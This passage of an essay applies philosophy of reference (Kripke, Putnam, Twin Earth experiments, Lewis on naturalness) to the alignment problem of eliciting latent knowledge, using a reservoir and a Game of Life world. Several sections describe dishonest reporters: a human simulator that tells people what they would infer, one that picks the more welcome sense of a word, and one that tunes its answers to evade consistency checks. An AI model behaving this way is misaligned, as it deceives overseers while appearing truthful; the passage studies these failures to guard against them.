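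Kripke also held that words like "water" are rigid designators, which refer to the same thing in every possible situation. *To what do psychiatric diagnoses refer?* explains that if "water" rigidly designates H2O, then "water is H2O" is necessarily true, even though people needed experiments to discover it. When we describe a planet with XYZ in its lakes, our word "water" still refers to H2O, so we should say that the lakes contain no water.

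Putnam later distanced himself from Kripke's essentialism, the doctrine that each kind is defined by an underlying nature, though philosophers often speak of a single Kripke–Putnam view. *Externalism without Essentialism* argues that without this doctrine, Putnam's externalism cannot support his own verdict about Twin Earth. One reason to think so is that pointing to a glass of water settles very little about what "water" means unless something determines which similarities to the contents matter. If nature does not single out molecular structure, a speaker could just as well have meant anything drinkable that falls as rain.

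### Two variables that "water" could name

On the latent-variable view, "water" names a variable in the resident's model. Two different variables fit her use of the word. One is a role:

```
          Does this liquid have the nature of a clear,
          drinkable liquid of the sort that fills lakes?
                          ("water")
              /               |               \
             v                v                v
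       looks clear      tastes of nothing   quenches thirst
```

The other is a match in composition with the samples from which she learned the word:

```
   composition of                         composition of
   past samples                           this liquid
     |        \                            /        |
     |         v                          v         |
     |          Are these the same?                 |
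     |               ("water")                      |
     v                                              v
  how past samples                         how this liquid
  looked and tasted                        looks and tastes
```

She can have the second net without knowing any chemistry. Jylkkä calls beliefs of this sort "placeholder" beliefs about essence, meaning beliefs that past samples share some hidden nature, whatever it turns out to be.

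XYZ plays the role, so if "water" names the role variable, the true answer about the reservoir is yes. If it names the match in composition, the true answer is no. But her confidence will be about the same in either case. Suppose she thinks that 999 reservoirs in a thousand contain the same liquid as her past samples, that this liquid always passes when she looks at it and tastes it, and that a different liquid would pass one time in a hundred. After testing the reservoir, her estimate that the composition matches is

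0.999 / (0.999 + 0.001 × 0.01) ≈ 99.999%

She also puts the probability that the liquid plays the role close to 100%. She says "yes, it's water" on either reading, as she has about every glass in her life, so her past answers cannot show which variable she meant.

Her expectations are more informative. If she finds that the water from one lake corrodes a certain kind of pipe, she expects the next lake's water to do so too. The role net gives her no reason to expect this, because nothing in it links corrosion in one lake to corrosion in another. In the composition net, the unusual result is evidence about the hidden nature that the lakes share. People make such inferences all the time, so their models very likely include a variable for hidden composition. They clearly also include one for the role, since residents who want to fill a swimming pool don't think about molecules. A model with both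 variables doesn't determine which one the word refers to.

The composition reading and externalism still differ over a child who uses "water" for clear stuff in baths and puddles and has never thought of hidden composition. On the latent-variable view, her word can only name the role, because her model contains no other candidate. Most externalists would say that her word does not apply to XYZ, because she learned it from samples of H2O and from people who use it for H2O.

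### A rule in the head

David Chalmers and Frank Jackson are the best-known defenders of an attempt to keep what is right in both views. It goes by the name of two-dimensional semantics. The idea is that a speaker has in his head a rule that takes his surroundings to a referent, and that the world supplies the surroundings. For water the rule is roughly "whatever liquid actually plays the role around here, and anything with the same composition". Applied to the two planets, the rule gives these results:

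| Where the speaker learned the word | A sample of H2O | A sample of XYZ |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | water | not water |
| Twin Earth | not water | water |

Both Oscars know the whole table, in the sense that each would judge by it once he had the facts. Neither can tell by introspection which row applies to him. The row for Earth gives Kripke's necessary truth that water is H2O, because with that row fixed, only H2O counts as water, wherever the sample is. But a person who does not yet know the composition of her own lakes cannot rule out the other row. We can imagine discovering that the liquid we have always called water is not H2O, which is one of the intuitions that, according to *To what do psychiatric diagnoses refer?*, the causal theory leaves unexplained.

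The composition net expresses this rule as a graph. Both Oscars have the same net, but its variable for the composition of past samples has the value H2O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. So Putnam can be right that the two men's words are true of different liquids, even though a researcher who looked only at their models would find no difference. An AI could learn the net from people, fill in the value from its own model of the world, and tell the resident that the reservoir does not contain water.

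Many externalists deny that the head contains any such complete rule. Martí's *The Semantics of Natural Kind Terms* describes Kripke and Putnam's position as the claim that facts beyond a competent speaker's grasp can help determine what her words refer to. Putnam's concepts of elm and beech were identical, so any rule he could have extracted from them would have picked out the same trees for both words. He could add "whatever the people I learned the word from call an elm", but the rule would then depend on other people and on the trees to determine what "elm" refers to.

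The phrase "same composition" raises a similar problem. Oscar1 had no idea in 1750 which differences between liquids make them different liquids. Heavy water is a real example. It looks like ordinary water, but its hydrogen is deuterium, a heavier form of the element. Joseph LaPorte imagined a Deuterium Earth with an ocean of heavy water and argued that chemists did not discover that heavy water is a kind of water. He thought speakers could have decided the matter either way, and that H2O content is neither necessary nor sufficient for fixing the reference of "water". Massimi (2012), in *Dwatery ocean*, raises a difficulty for this account. If LaPorte is even partly right, though, the rule in Oscar1's head did not settle whether heavy water is water, and facts about the liquid could not settle it by themselves.

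Defenders of the rule can argue that externalists also rely on judgements about cases as evidence. Haukioja, in *Intuitions, Externalism, and Conceptual Analysis*, questions the widespread view that reflecting on one's concept of a natural kind reveals nothing substantial about what fixes its reference. Jylkkä goes further, holding that what a concept refers to depends on how we would apply it in actual and possible cases. Philosophers judge that gaseous gold is gold, and they test every theory of reference against judgements like this one. He argues that if these judgements had no bearing on reference, they would not be evidence for Kripke's theory or any other.

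That is a good argument that people already have part of the rule, but it doesn't show that the rule is complete. The answer to the resident's question depends on whether her rule covers XYZ. If it does, an AI that understands her well enough can apply it to facts she doesn't have. If it doesn't, the AI has no answer to report yet, and by confidently saying "no" it would be making the decision for her.

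### Tea, salt water and H2O

Psychologists have tried to find out what the rule contains by asking people. They mostly start from psychological essentialism, the theory that people believe things have hidden natures that make them what they are. If the strong form of this theory holds for water, people should call a liquid "water" when they think it contains H2O and not when they think it doesn't.

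Malt (1994), in *Water Is Not H2O*, tested this prediction in four experiments with 159 undergraduates. Some of them estimated how much H2O was in liquids that people call water, and others did the same for liquids that people don't call water. Neither the presence nor the proportion of H2O accounted well for the names. Participants judged tea to be 91% H2O and salt water to be 83%, so any threshold low enough to include salt water also includes tea. An AI that translated "water" as "liquid that is mostly H2O" would therefore misclassify tea as water. Other factors, such as a liquid's source and use, also seemed to matter.

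In Malt's last experiment, participants judged whether sentences such as "X is a type of water" were acceptable. She took the results to suggest that "water" has a strict sense, close to the one essentialists describe, and a more common sense that covers mixtures with varying amounts of H2O.

Thirty years later, Mazzuca, Arcovito and colleagues (2025), in *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask*, repeated most of this work in Italian with chemists as well as laypeople. They first asked 17 people to name types of water that were not too obvious. Four named white spirit, presumably because its Italian name is *acquaragia*, and one named a perfume, Acqua di Giò. They asked 15 others to name things that resemble water but are not called water, and six said the sea and five said rain.

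About ninety people then estimated H2O percentages:

| Average estimate of H2O content | Laypeople | Chemists |
|---|---|---|
| Liquids called water | 69% | 96% |
| Liquids not called water | 51% | 68% |

Chemists and laypeople both estimated a higher percentage of H2O in waters than in non-waters, but their average estimate for non-waters was still above half. In another experiment, participants rated how typical each example was of water. Laypeople's ratings were closely correlated with how central the liquid is to human life (r = 0.87) and unrelated to estimates of H2O. Chemists' ratings were almost as closely correlated with centrality (r = 0.80), although H2O estimates slightly improved the prediction of their ratings.

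The two groups differed more when they thought about composition. They were equally likely to accept ordinary examples as types of water, but chemists were more willing to call the same examples "only partly water". When 276 laypeople and 277 chemists rated how abstract the concepts are, laypeople found "H2O" more abstract than "water", while chemists saw no difference. An AI that learned the word from chemists might therefore answer the resident in a stricter sense than she had in mind.

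These results are weaker evidence against externalism than the papers' titles suggest. Barbara Abbott has argued that tea is water in the relevant sense and that people call it something else because a more informative name is available. She also thinks "water" is vague about how much impurity is allowed. Paul Bloom has suggested that people represent water both as a natural kind with an essence and as an artifact with functions. More importantly, the participants all judged mixtures that contain H2O, whereas the reservoir contains none.

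The results do give some reason to doubt that the kinds ordinary speakers recognise match the kinds scientists recognise. *Water is not H2O*, a philosophical article with almost the same title as Malt's, notes that externalists have often assumed a straightforward match. Such a match would let a chemist discover what an ordinary word is true of. Without it, an AI with perfect knowledge of chemistry would still have to find out which chemical kind, if any, the resident's word picks out.

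### What people say about Twin Earth

Until recently, most philosophers assumed that everybody shares Putnam's judgement about XYZ. In a 2018 study by Corcoran, participants read stories about lookalikes of water, gold and tigers and rated statements such as "The liquid is water." The mean rating fell near the middle of the scale, but most participants leaned clearly one way or the other.

In *Water is and is not H2O*, Tobia, Newman and Knobe (2020) suspected that both sides were right and that the way the question was asked had obscured this. They gave each of 600 people recruited online one story. In half of the stories, taken word for word from Corcoran, the thing looked just like the familiar kind but had a different inner nature. In the other half, it also looked different. Participants then chose between three statements: that the thing belongs to the kind, that it doesn't, and that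 there is a sense in which it does, although "ultimately", if you think about what it really means to be water (or gold, or a tiger), there is a sense in which it is not truly water (or gold, or a tiger) at all. The analysis covers the 391 people who passed two comprehension checks.

| Story | "It is" | "It is not" | "In one sense it is, in another it is not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like water, is not H2O | 21% | 25% | 54% |
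| Looks like gold, different inside | 6% | 26% | 68% |
| Looks like a tiger, different inside | 21% | 37% | 42% |
| Does not look like water, is not H2O | 4% | 81% | 15% |

Only a quarter gave Putnam's answer, that the lookalike liquid is not water. His supporters can point out that 79% chose a statement implying that it is not water in at least some sense, but counted the same way, 75% chose one implying that it is water in some sense.

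The long third statement could attract people who simply want a compromise, so the researchers asked 182 new participants to rate its two halves separately from 1 to 7. For lookalikes, the average rating was 4.73 for the claim that "there's a sense in which" they belong to the kind and 4.39 for the claim that they ultimately don't. Both averages are slightly above the midpoint of 4.

In a further experiment with 456 people, some read that a university had to provide its students with water for practical science tests, and others read that a town did not allow residents to build home pools of water without approval. People were more inclined to count the lookalike as water under the town's rule than under the university's. The same pattern appeared with a more realistic story about genetically modified salmon, both among 150 people online and among 193 graduate students, most of them at Harvard,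 Princeton, Stanford and Yale, who took longer to answer.

Tobia and colleagues compare "water" with "book", which can mean a bound object or the work printed in it. On this reading, one sense of "water" concerns superficial properties and the other concerns the deeper properties that usually explain them. The two senses agree in nearly every case in this world, so nobody has to notice the difference. Tobia and colleagues admit that their results allow other explanations. People might call XYZ water only loosely, or they might think it is a borderline case of a single category, as a man of 5'11" is a borderline case of tall.

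There is other evidence for two senses. Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon had already argued in *Ambiguous Reference* (2016) that words for natural kinds take a causal-historical reading in some conversations and a descriptive one in others, and that people switch easily between the two. Genone and Lombrozo's *Concept possession, experimental semantics, and hybrid theories of reference* (2012) builds on work by Edouard Machery and colleagues, who found that people use both causal and descriptive information to judge what a proper name refers to, and that the balance varies between cultures. Tobia and colleagues cite Genone and Lombrozo's experiments, among others, as evidence that deeper properties are not people's only criterion for kinds.

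Machery's group later tested a water story in ten countries. According to Mazzuca and colleagues, Indonesian and Indian participants were less inclined than Americans to judge the lookalike by its hidden structure. But in a story about lemons that become like oranges after an explosion, the same two groups were more inclined than Americans to judge by hidden nature. People with more education relied more on hidden structure, especially for water. If "water" does have two meanings, how often people use each probably depends on where they went to school and for how long.

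Jussi Haukioja and his colleagues have collected most of the evidence on the other side, but it is mixed. Jylkkä's thesis includes two experiments, done with Haukioja and Henri Railo, whose results favoured a strict externalist theory over one on which kind words are ambiguous. Then, in three experiments in *Reports from Twin Earth* (2019), Haukioja, Nyquist and Jylkkä found that ordinary speakers treat both appearance and underlying nature as central. Haukioja and colleagues also found that judgements varied by degree, in proportion to how closely a new sample resembled the standard ones. This is a problem for both externalists and internalists, who usually expect a yes or a no.

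*Are Natural Kind Terms Ambiguous?* (2023), by Haukioja, Jylkkä and two others, is the most direct test of the ambiguity view. They told 600 people about the discovery of samples that look exactly like a familiar kind but differ in deep structure, such as a watery liquid that is not H2O. They used three sets of questions to ask whether the sample belonged to the kind. The answers did not match the ambiguity view's predictions and were consistent with underlying essence being the only criterion for belonging to a kind.

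That is hard to reconcile with 54% choosing the two-sense statement. The wording of the questions probably explains some of the conflict, since a sentence that begins "there's a sense in which" encourages people to look for one. Devitt and Porter (2021), in *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms*, reject the whole method. They say researchers should test theories of reference against how people use words, not against people's intuitions about what words refer to. Until more researchers have done that, it would be unwise to train an AI on the assumption that "water" has one sense, or that it has two.

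### What the reporter should say

Narrow elicitation requires an answer that would be unambiguous to someone who knew the facts. Twin Earth is a good test of this condition because the story tells participants the liquid's composition and everything else that matters. Those whom Tobia and colleagues counted had also shown that they understood the story, yet they split three ways. On that evidence, "Is this water?" is narrow when asked about a tap but not when asked about the reservoir. On the evidence of *Are Natural Kind Terms Ambiguous?*, it may be narrow for the reservoir too, and the answer is no.

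Ordinary training data would not distinguish between the two senses. If the labelled examples are rivers, wells and glasses of gin, a reporter that translates "water" as the role, one that translates it as the composition, and the human simulator all give the same answers. Their answers differ only for the reservoir, where the composition translator answers no and the other two answer yes.

A "yes" is therefore poor evidence about whether the reporter is honest. It helps if the resident also asks whether anyone has replaced the liquid since yesterday, because the role translator will say yes and the human simulator will say no. She can also ask why things look as they do, as ARC suggests. She thinks the reservoir is full because rain fell on the hills and ran down into it. That explanation is false, and an AI that meets ARC's standard must not tell her it is true, whatever "water" refers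 to.

This way out depends on somebody having tampered with the reservoir. Suppose instead that people from Earth, with no laboratory and no memory of chemistry, settle on a planet where XYZ falls as rain. They too ask the AI whether their lake contains water. Nobody has replaced anything, and the lake looks the way it does because rain ran down from the hills. The settlers' beliefs about the lake are all true if "rain" and "water" name roles, but mostly false if the words name a chemical composition. There is no suspicious cause for the AI to find, so it has to choose a reading or give both.

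The externalist's answer would also change over time. The lake does not contain water in the first settlers' sense of the word. Their great-grandchildren would learn the word from people who had used it for XYZ all their lives, and most externalists would say that the great-grandchildren's "water" is true of XYZ. The change would be gradual, because for a generation or so the samples people had called water would be partly H2O and partly XYZ. During that time, the assumption behind Putnam's account of pointing would be false. The settlers' beliefs and nets could stay the same throughout.

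An honest reporter can give the same two-part answer for both the reservoir and the lake: "You can drink it and use it as you use water, but it is a different substance from what you had before." In Tobia and colleagues' sample, a bare "yes" would have matched the view of 21% of people and a bare "no" that of 25%. The longer answer is true on every reading of "water". If the word turns out to have only one sense, the only drawback is that the resident learns one thing she didn't need to know.

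To give such an answer, though, the reporter has to recognise that the question has two meanings, which lead to different answers in this case, and nothing in the training described so far rewards it for that. Training a reporter to give answers that people approve of could make things worse. A reporter that always picked the more welcome sense could say "yes" here, because people prefer to hear that their reservoir is full of water, and "no" to a resident who hopes that the town's rule about pools does not apply to hers. Each answer would be true in one sense of "water", so nobody who checked the answers one at a time would find a false one.

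## Objects in the Game of Life: a case where the answers can be computed

The answers about the reservoir rested partly on guesswork because nobody can write out everything a resident believes about water. Christiano and colleagues have the same difficulty with their example of diamonds and cameras, which they admit they describe imprecisely. In an appendix, they restate the problem of eliciting latent knowledge in a world where they can fully specify the physics, the AI's model and the human model.

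### A world of cells

The Game of Life, which John Conway devised, takes place on a grid of square cells. Each cell is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. At each step, all the cells change together by three rules:

1. A live cell with two or three live neighbours survives.
2. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive.
3. Every other cell is dead at the next step.

Some patterns, such as the block, never change under these rules. The block is a 2×2 square of live cells, each with three live neighbours, and no dead cell beside it has more than two. Other patterns move, such as the glider, which has five live cells and regains its shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal.

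The predictor in the appendix has the rules built in. It starts with a probability for every history of the grid that obeys them, discards the histories that conflict with its observations, and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. It then uses these probabilities to make its forecasts.

The people in this world never see a cell. They see only the number of live cells in each square of 1,000 by 1,000, and they explain these numbers by a short list of objects:

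| Type | Live cells | Behaviour | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Varies | Grows and shrinks randomly | Two objects collide |
| Stable | Varies | Still | Active turns into it on 10% of steps |
| A | 4 | Still | Active decays to it on 5% of steps |
| B | 3 | Moves back and forth | Active decays to it on 3% of steps |
| C | 6–8 | Flickers between 6 and 8 | Active decays to it on 1% of steps |
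| D | 5 | Moves diagonally at speed 1 | Active emits it on 2% of steps |
| E | 13 | Moves along rows or columns at speed 2 | Active emits it on 0.1% of steps |

People reason as the predictor does, but about histories of objects. They discard those that don't fit the counts and think it unlikely that an object will behave out of character. If someone asks where the D at (4, 10) at time 30 will be at time 34, they answer (5, 11), and a real glider would be there. (Christiano and colleagues don't explain how a count over a million cells could place an object so exactly.)

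### The two reporters as algorithms

Suppose that every question has the form "What is the probability that this place contains this object at this time?" The intended translator, which is the direct translator for this world, answers as follows:

1. Look up the pattern of cells that corresponds to the object.
2. For each history that the predictor still thinks possible, look at the grid at the time in question.
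3. If the pattern is at that place, add the probability of that history to a running total.
4. Report the total.

The human simulator uses the same histories differently:

1. For each history, work out the counts that people would see.
2. Run people's own inference on those counts.
3. Note how probable people would then think it that the object is at that place and time.
4. Average these figures, weighting each by the predictor's probability for the history.

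Here are three patterns that never change, with live cells marked `#`:

```
   block        tub         pond

   # #         . # .       . # # .
   # #         # . #       # . . #
               . # .       # . . #
                           . # # .
```

The pond is a simple test case, though it is not one of ARC's examples. A square's count has stayed at eight for a long time, and people suspect that it holds two As side by side. The predictor has tracked the earlier collision and represents the pond it left. The translator finds no A in any history and answers 0%, while the simulator reproduces people's suspicion. The translator is right under both theories of reference. Half a pond would not stay still on its own, so nothing in the square has four cells and stays still, and nothing there is the kind of thing people have called an A.

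### The honest reporter can be the longer program

One idea for favouring the direct translator was to penalise complicated reporters, in the hope that imitating a person takes a more complicated program than translating does. The Game of Life shows how this can fail. Most steps in both algorithms are simple to write down. The translator's complexity comes mainly from its list of cell patterns, and the simulator's from its description of how objects behave.

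As objects get bigger, the list of patterns grows in proportion to the number of cells, because it has to specify every cell. A description of behaviour grows more slowly. "Moves along rows at speed 2" is the same length for a large object as for a small one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pattern takes one bit per cell and a description of behaviour takes 50 bits plus 10 for each doubling in size from one cell. For an object of 16 cells, the translator needs 16 bits and the simulator needs 90. At 1,024 cells they need 1,024 and 150, and at about a million cells they need about a million and 250.

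A penalty on computing time has the same weakness. The translator has to compare every cell in the pattern with the grid, so larger patterns take it longer. Christiano and colleagues assume that people observe larger objects more coarsely, so human inference takes little longer as objects grow.

They claim only that this is possible. A large pattern might have a short description, for example as the result of running a small one for a thousand steps. A predictor that had to be fast might already store gliders as units, and the translator would only need to find them. But ARC wants a method that works in the worst case, and there is no guarantee that the predictor will make translation this easy.

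The penalty favours short reporters, so it would also push "A" towards naming a role rather than a particular pattern, whatever people meant by the word. The appendix does not mention this effect. In the translator's first step, a function returns "the cell pattern" for each object, so someone must already have decided which pattern each word stands for. A rival translator could replace the pattern with a test, such as "a still object with 1,000 live cells", which is much shorter than a list of 1,000 cells.

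### A tub among the blocks

This constructed example uses ARC's table. Every A that people have encountered was a block. A collision now leaves a steady count of four, which fits either a block or a tub, because both have four live cells and never change. But the predictor also has the earlier counts. Among the histories that fit all the counts, those that end in a tub have 99% of the probability and those that end in a block have 1%. Knowing this helps the predictor, because a glider that hits a tub can leave different debris from one that hits a block.

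Someone asks for the probability that the object is an A. To answer, the human simulator needs the share of Stables that have exactly four live cells, which is missing from ARC's table. Suppose it is one in fifty.

| Reporter | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Translator, "A" names the role (still, four live cells) | 0.99 + 0.01 | 100% |
| Translator, "A" names the pattern of past samples | 0.01 | 1% |
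| Human simulator | 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.10 × 0.02) | about 96% |

As with the reservoir, either a translator or the simulator could give an answer close to "yes". The pond case distinguishes them because the role translator counts the cells that are really there.

An externalist who says that a tub is not an A has to explain what makes two things the same kind in this world. Requiring identical arrangements of cells is too strict, because a glider goes through four shapes as it moves and can travel in four directions, so "D" covers sixteen patterns. A better standard counts two patterns as the same kind if one turns into the other as the rules run, or if one is a rotation or reflection of the other. This standard groups all the gliders together and separates the tub from the block. It has the same role here as chemical composition has for water.

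On the latent-variable view, "A" stands for a variable in the people's table, and the tub fits that variable's row. The tub also fits the row for "Stable", a still object of any size. So if the tub is not an A, people already have a word for it, and the translator that goes by past samples would assign a 99% probability to its being a Stable. The table doesn't determine which row takes precedence.

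The difficulty would grow with larger objects. Suppose people used "F" for a type of still pattern with eight live cells, and every F so far had been a pond. There are nine still patterns of eight cells, not counting rotations, reflections and pairs of blocks. Each of the other eight patterns could be an F or not, so 2⁸ = 256 meanings of "F" are consistent with everything people have said about Fs.

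### Words for what people cannot follow

Neither "Active" nor "Stable" corresponds to a single pattern, so the translator cannot look them up and would need a rule for each. "Stable" might mean any pattern other than an A that is the same at the next step. "Active" might mean any clump that has not yet settled into still, repeating or travelling parts.

With this rule, people are badly wrong about Actives. The R-pentomino, a clump of five cells, takes 1,103 steps to settle. According to the table, an Active turns into something else on 19% of steps, so the probability that one lasts even 100 steps is 0.81¹⁰⁰, less than one in a billion. The translator would nevertheless assign probability 1 to this one lasting. The R-pentomino's behavior isn't random either, and it always leaves the same debris, including eight blocks, six gliders and four blinkers (rows of three cells, which people call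 Bs). It seems natural to say that people have false beliefs about Actives, which fits externalism.

But Christiano and colleagues introduce these types as catch-alls for confusing counts, comparing them to the way we fall back on size, speed and colour when we can't tell what something is. So "Active" might mean "changing in a way we can't follow". A huge pattern that repeats only every million steps never settles, but it isn't on its way to settling either, so the rule doesn't clearly cover it. If "Active" describes people's own confusion, the pattern is Active. The human simulator would then give the right answer, because the question is about what people can make of the counts.

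### Putnam's relabelling

In the tub example, "A" could have either of two sensible meanings. Putnam later argued that every word also has countless absurd meanings that fit everything people say equally well. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The incoherence of metaphysical realism* dates the change in his philosophy to 1976, soon after his work on Twin Earth. He was arguing against metaphysical realism, the doctrine that the world is as it is independently of our theories, so that even a theory with every virtue we could ask for might be false.

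In *Models and Reality*, Putnam (1980) imagines an interpretation on which "cat" refers to dogs, "dog" refers to cats, and all other words change meaning to compensate. He gave another version in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). PhilPapers' *The model theoretic argument* describes a version in which "cat" applies to things that might be cherries. *Putnam's model theoretic argument* (Iseda 1997) illustrates the 1981 version using a model with three words and five things.

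The trick also works in the Game of Life. Suppose that the northern square contains only a block and the southern square only a glider. One interpretation is the intended one, and the other exchanges the two objects throughout:

| Expression | Intended interpretation | Rival interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "The northern object" | the block | the glider |
| "The southern object" | the glider | the block |
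| "is an A" | true of the block | true of the glider |
| "is a D" | true of the glider | true of the block |
| "keeps still" | true of the block | true of the glider |
| "produces the northern count of 4" | true of the block | true of the glider |

"The northern object is an A" is true on both interpretations. On the rival one, it means that the glider belongs to a class containing only the glider. "The southern object keeps still" is false on both. In general, let π be any permutation of the things in the domain. If a name refers to x, make it refer to π(x) instead, and if a word is true of x, make it true of π(x) instead. Each simple sentence then keeps its truth value. Sentences built with words such as "not", "and" and "every" also keep theirs, because π neither adds nor removes anything.

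A reporter that used the rival interpretation consistently would do no harm, because it would answer every question exactly as the intended translator does, even about ponds and tubs. The danger is an interpretation that makes people's answers true only because it was chosen to do so.

Such interpretations are easy to find. *Putnam's Paradox* (Lewis 1984) states the general result that almost any world can satisfy almost any theory, unless the world has too few things in it or the theory contradicts itself. People who see the pond's steady eight believe that the square contains two As. This belief is consistent, and the grid contains plenty of things, so some interpretation makes it true. For example, "A" could stand for the left and right halves of the pond, with "keeps still" and their other terms reinterpreted to fit.

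A reporter could therefore work out what people would say and then look for an interpretation of the predictor's state that makes those answers true. It would formally be a translator, and its reports would all be "true" under that interpretation, but they would be the same answers the human simulator gives. Training could well favour such a reporter. French speakers can correct a student who misunderstands them, but the reporter gets no such correction from the predictor, only from people who are wrong about the pond.

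Researchers could require the same interpretation for all questions and all states of the grid. This would exclude a reporter that changes its interpretation each time, but not the human simulator, which always uses "A" for whatever leads people to infer an A from the counts.

A bad reporter would find it harder to pass a check that its answers fit together, but it may still be able to. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, an innocent-looking feature of some plans for the vault, X, helps them tamper with the camera. The predictor gives plans with X a 49% chance of tampering and, independently, a 1% chance that the vault stops the thief. People notice X but don't know what it does. When the diamond looks safe, they think that tampering and a successful defence are about equally likely explanations, and that both together would be a strange coincidence. Over all the plans with X, the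 human simulator therefore gives each a probability of 25% but both together only 0.5%. Independent events with those probabilities would coincide about 6% of the time, so the researchers could penalise the reporter for this odd negative correlation.

But a reporter could start with the human simulator's answers, search for correlations that people would find suspicious, and adjust the answers to remove them. Christiano and colleagues sketch such a reporter and suggest that it might take little compute to run. It might need a model only twice the size of a person's to find where people go wrong, while the predictor could be a trillion times the size. Like Putnam's rival interpretation, the reporter can be adjusted to satisfy each new condition.

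### Requiring the right cause

The most obvious objection to the relabelling is that gliders had nothing to do with the northern count. If "A" refers to whatever has caused people to say "A", then it refers to blocks, since blocks produced the steady counts of four. It then doesn't refer to gliders, or to the halves of ponds, since no pond ever led people to learn the word.

Putnam had helped create causal theories of reference, but he denied that they could solve this problem. His theory and Kripke's explained how speakers pass a reference on, and assumed that somebody could already single out a thing to name it. In another version, a word refers to the dominant source of the beliefs that contain it, but Putnam remarks that the main source of our beliefs about electrons may be textbooks. Similarly, most people in the Game of Life might know about Es, which an Active emits on one step in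 a thousand, only from the table.

Putnam's main reply is that a causal theory is "just more theory". If someone adds the sentence "'A' refers to whatever causes people to say 'A'" to their beliefs, the rival interpretation can make that sentence true too by giving "causes" a different meaning, as it did with "produces" in the last row of the table of expressions. To prevent this, he says, "causes" would have to be attached to one definite relation "with metaphysical glue".

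Putnam took the argument to refute the realism that led to it, not to show that we might be talking about cherries when we say "cat". He proposed that understanding a language means mastering ways of verifying its sentences. That would be a problem for ELK, because people in the Game of Life verify that something is an A by looking at the counts, so the human simulator would seem to report just what the sentence requires. But Putnam allows verification procedures to evolve, and people with better instruments would find out about the pond. So his view need not endorse a reporter that relies on what people can check today. It is harder to say what his view implies about a difference that no observer could ever detect.

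Lewis replies that Putnam has misunderstood what a constraint is. To satisfy a causal constraint, an interpretation has to assign to each word something that really stands in the causal relation to it. Making the sentences of a causal theory come out true isn't enough. Lewis accepts that a sceptic can keep asking what the words of this reply refer to, and that nobody can answer without using more words. But he says this shows only that the rules of debate favour the sceptic.

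The distinction has a practical meaning for a reporter. Researchers could train it to say "yes" when asked whether its word "A" refers to whatever produces the counts, but any reporter can learn this, including the human simulator. To test what the reporter responds to, they could instead edit the predictor's state to replace the pond with two separate blocks, then ask again whether the square contains an A. The count is eight both times, so the human simulator's answer stays the same, while the translator's goes from 0% to 100%.

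The test is easy in the Game of Life because the researchers know how the predictor stores its cells, but in a neural network nobody knows where to make the change. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later planned to check whether the usual explanation accounts for a forecast, which also involves examining the predictor's computation directly. ARC suggested that causal scrubbing, Redwood Research's technique for testing hypotheses about what the parts of a network do, might provide a suitable notion of explanation.

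### Preferring natural kinds

Lewis defends causal constraints against Putnam but doesn't rely on one himself. He thinks causal theories sometimes give the wrong referent, and he would rather include causes in the descriptions that speakers associate with their words. He therefore needs another constraint, which he develops from a proposal by G. H. Merrill. On this view, most of the countless classes of things are arbitrary, and only a few mark real similarities in nature. Words refer to those few classes unless there is a good reason for them not to.

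Lewis thinks naturalness comes in degrees. The class of silver things is more natural than the class of metal things, which is more natural than the class of green things. The most natural properties are the fundamental ones that physics discovers, such as mass and charge, and other properties are less natural the longer their definitions in terms of these. On his view, the correct interpretation strikes the best balance between making people's beliefs true and giving their words natural referents. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* points out that Lewis used a simplified theory of reference in this argument as a stand-in for his own, more sophisticated one.

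van Fraassen (1997), in *Putnam's Paradox*, calls the underlying position "anti-nominalism", since it treats classes as real and divides them into natural and arbitrary ones. Putnam called such talk "spooky" and "medieval-sounding". Lewis asks what is wrong with sounding medieval, and says that anyone who takes physics at face value already believes that some properties are special.

The Game of Life suits Lewis's proposal because we know its fundamental properties: being alive, being dead and being next to something. "Two-by-two square of live cells with dead cells around it" is a short definition in these terms, whereas "left half of a pond, but only when people are looking at the count" is longer and has to mention people, so Lewis can dismiss it.

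Machine learning researchers might hope to get the same effect by penalising complicated reporters, but the two preferences can conflict. Lewis prefers natural referents, whereas the penalty depends on the length of the program that finds the referent. A spaceship of a million cells may be as good a kind as a glider, but its pattern still takes a million bits to write down. In a real predictor, nobody has a list of the basic variables from which to measure the length of a definition.

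The preference for natural referents doesn't settle whether the tub is an A either. "Two-by-two square" and "still object with four live cells" are both short, and both make everything people have said true. The first has the advantage of picking out a single shape, but the second includes everything that people's model treats alike. Lewis expects some cases like this. He says that if two candidates fit a word about equally well and no other candidate fits better, the word refers to both, and a sensible realist won't demand more precision. He contrasts this moderate indeterminacy with Putnam's radical kind, in which the rival interpretations have little in common.

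If "A" is moderately indeterminate, a reporter that answers "100%" or "1%" is settling a question that people left open. A better reply is that the object stays still and has four live cells, like every A so far, but is almost certainly a different shape. People who have never seen a cell may not know how to use the information about shape, so the reporter should add that if a glider hits this object, the counts may not change as they did before.

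## Trees: when two different models must share a variable

In the Game of Life, "A" was ambiguous because a shape and a role both fitted every A that people had met. Many everyday concepts, such as "tree", seem less prone to this ambiguity. According to *The Pointers Problem*, "tree" names a pattern that even an alien could notice. An alien that wants to make good predictions can use the pattern whatever else it believes.

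For a concept like this, the variable in a person's model and the pattern in the world would coincide, so the two theories of reference would differ little. It would also help with ELK, because the predictor would contain something for a reporter to translate. But an alien that could notice trees might still not need a variable for them. Wentworth and Lorell have looked for conditions under which any good model has to contain a given variable.

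### The natural abstraction hypothesis

In the 2022 AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth treats abstraction as mostly a matter of how the world is structured, regardless of which minds observe it. The natural abstraction hypothesis adds that evolution and training select systems whose internal organisation reflects that structure, so very different minds should end up with many of the same high-level concepts. He wants to keep the two ideas distinct so that the link between them is a claim that could be false.

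The bacterium *E. coli*, which swims towards sugar, is one of his examples of a system that seems to model its surroundings. It tracks whether the sugar concentration is rising, using molecules on its surface that gain and lose phosphate groups. It keeps swimming while the concentration rises, and when the concentration falls, it tumbles and sets off in a random direction. A chemist predicting where the bacteria will gather would also need a variable for where the sugar is increasing, though her model of the dish would be different in almost every other way.

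### Mediation and redundancy

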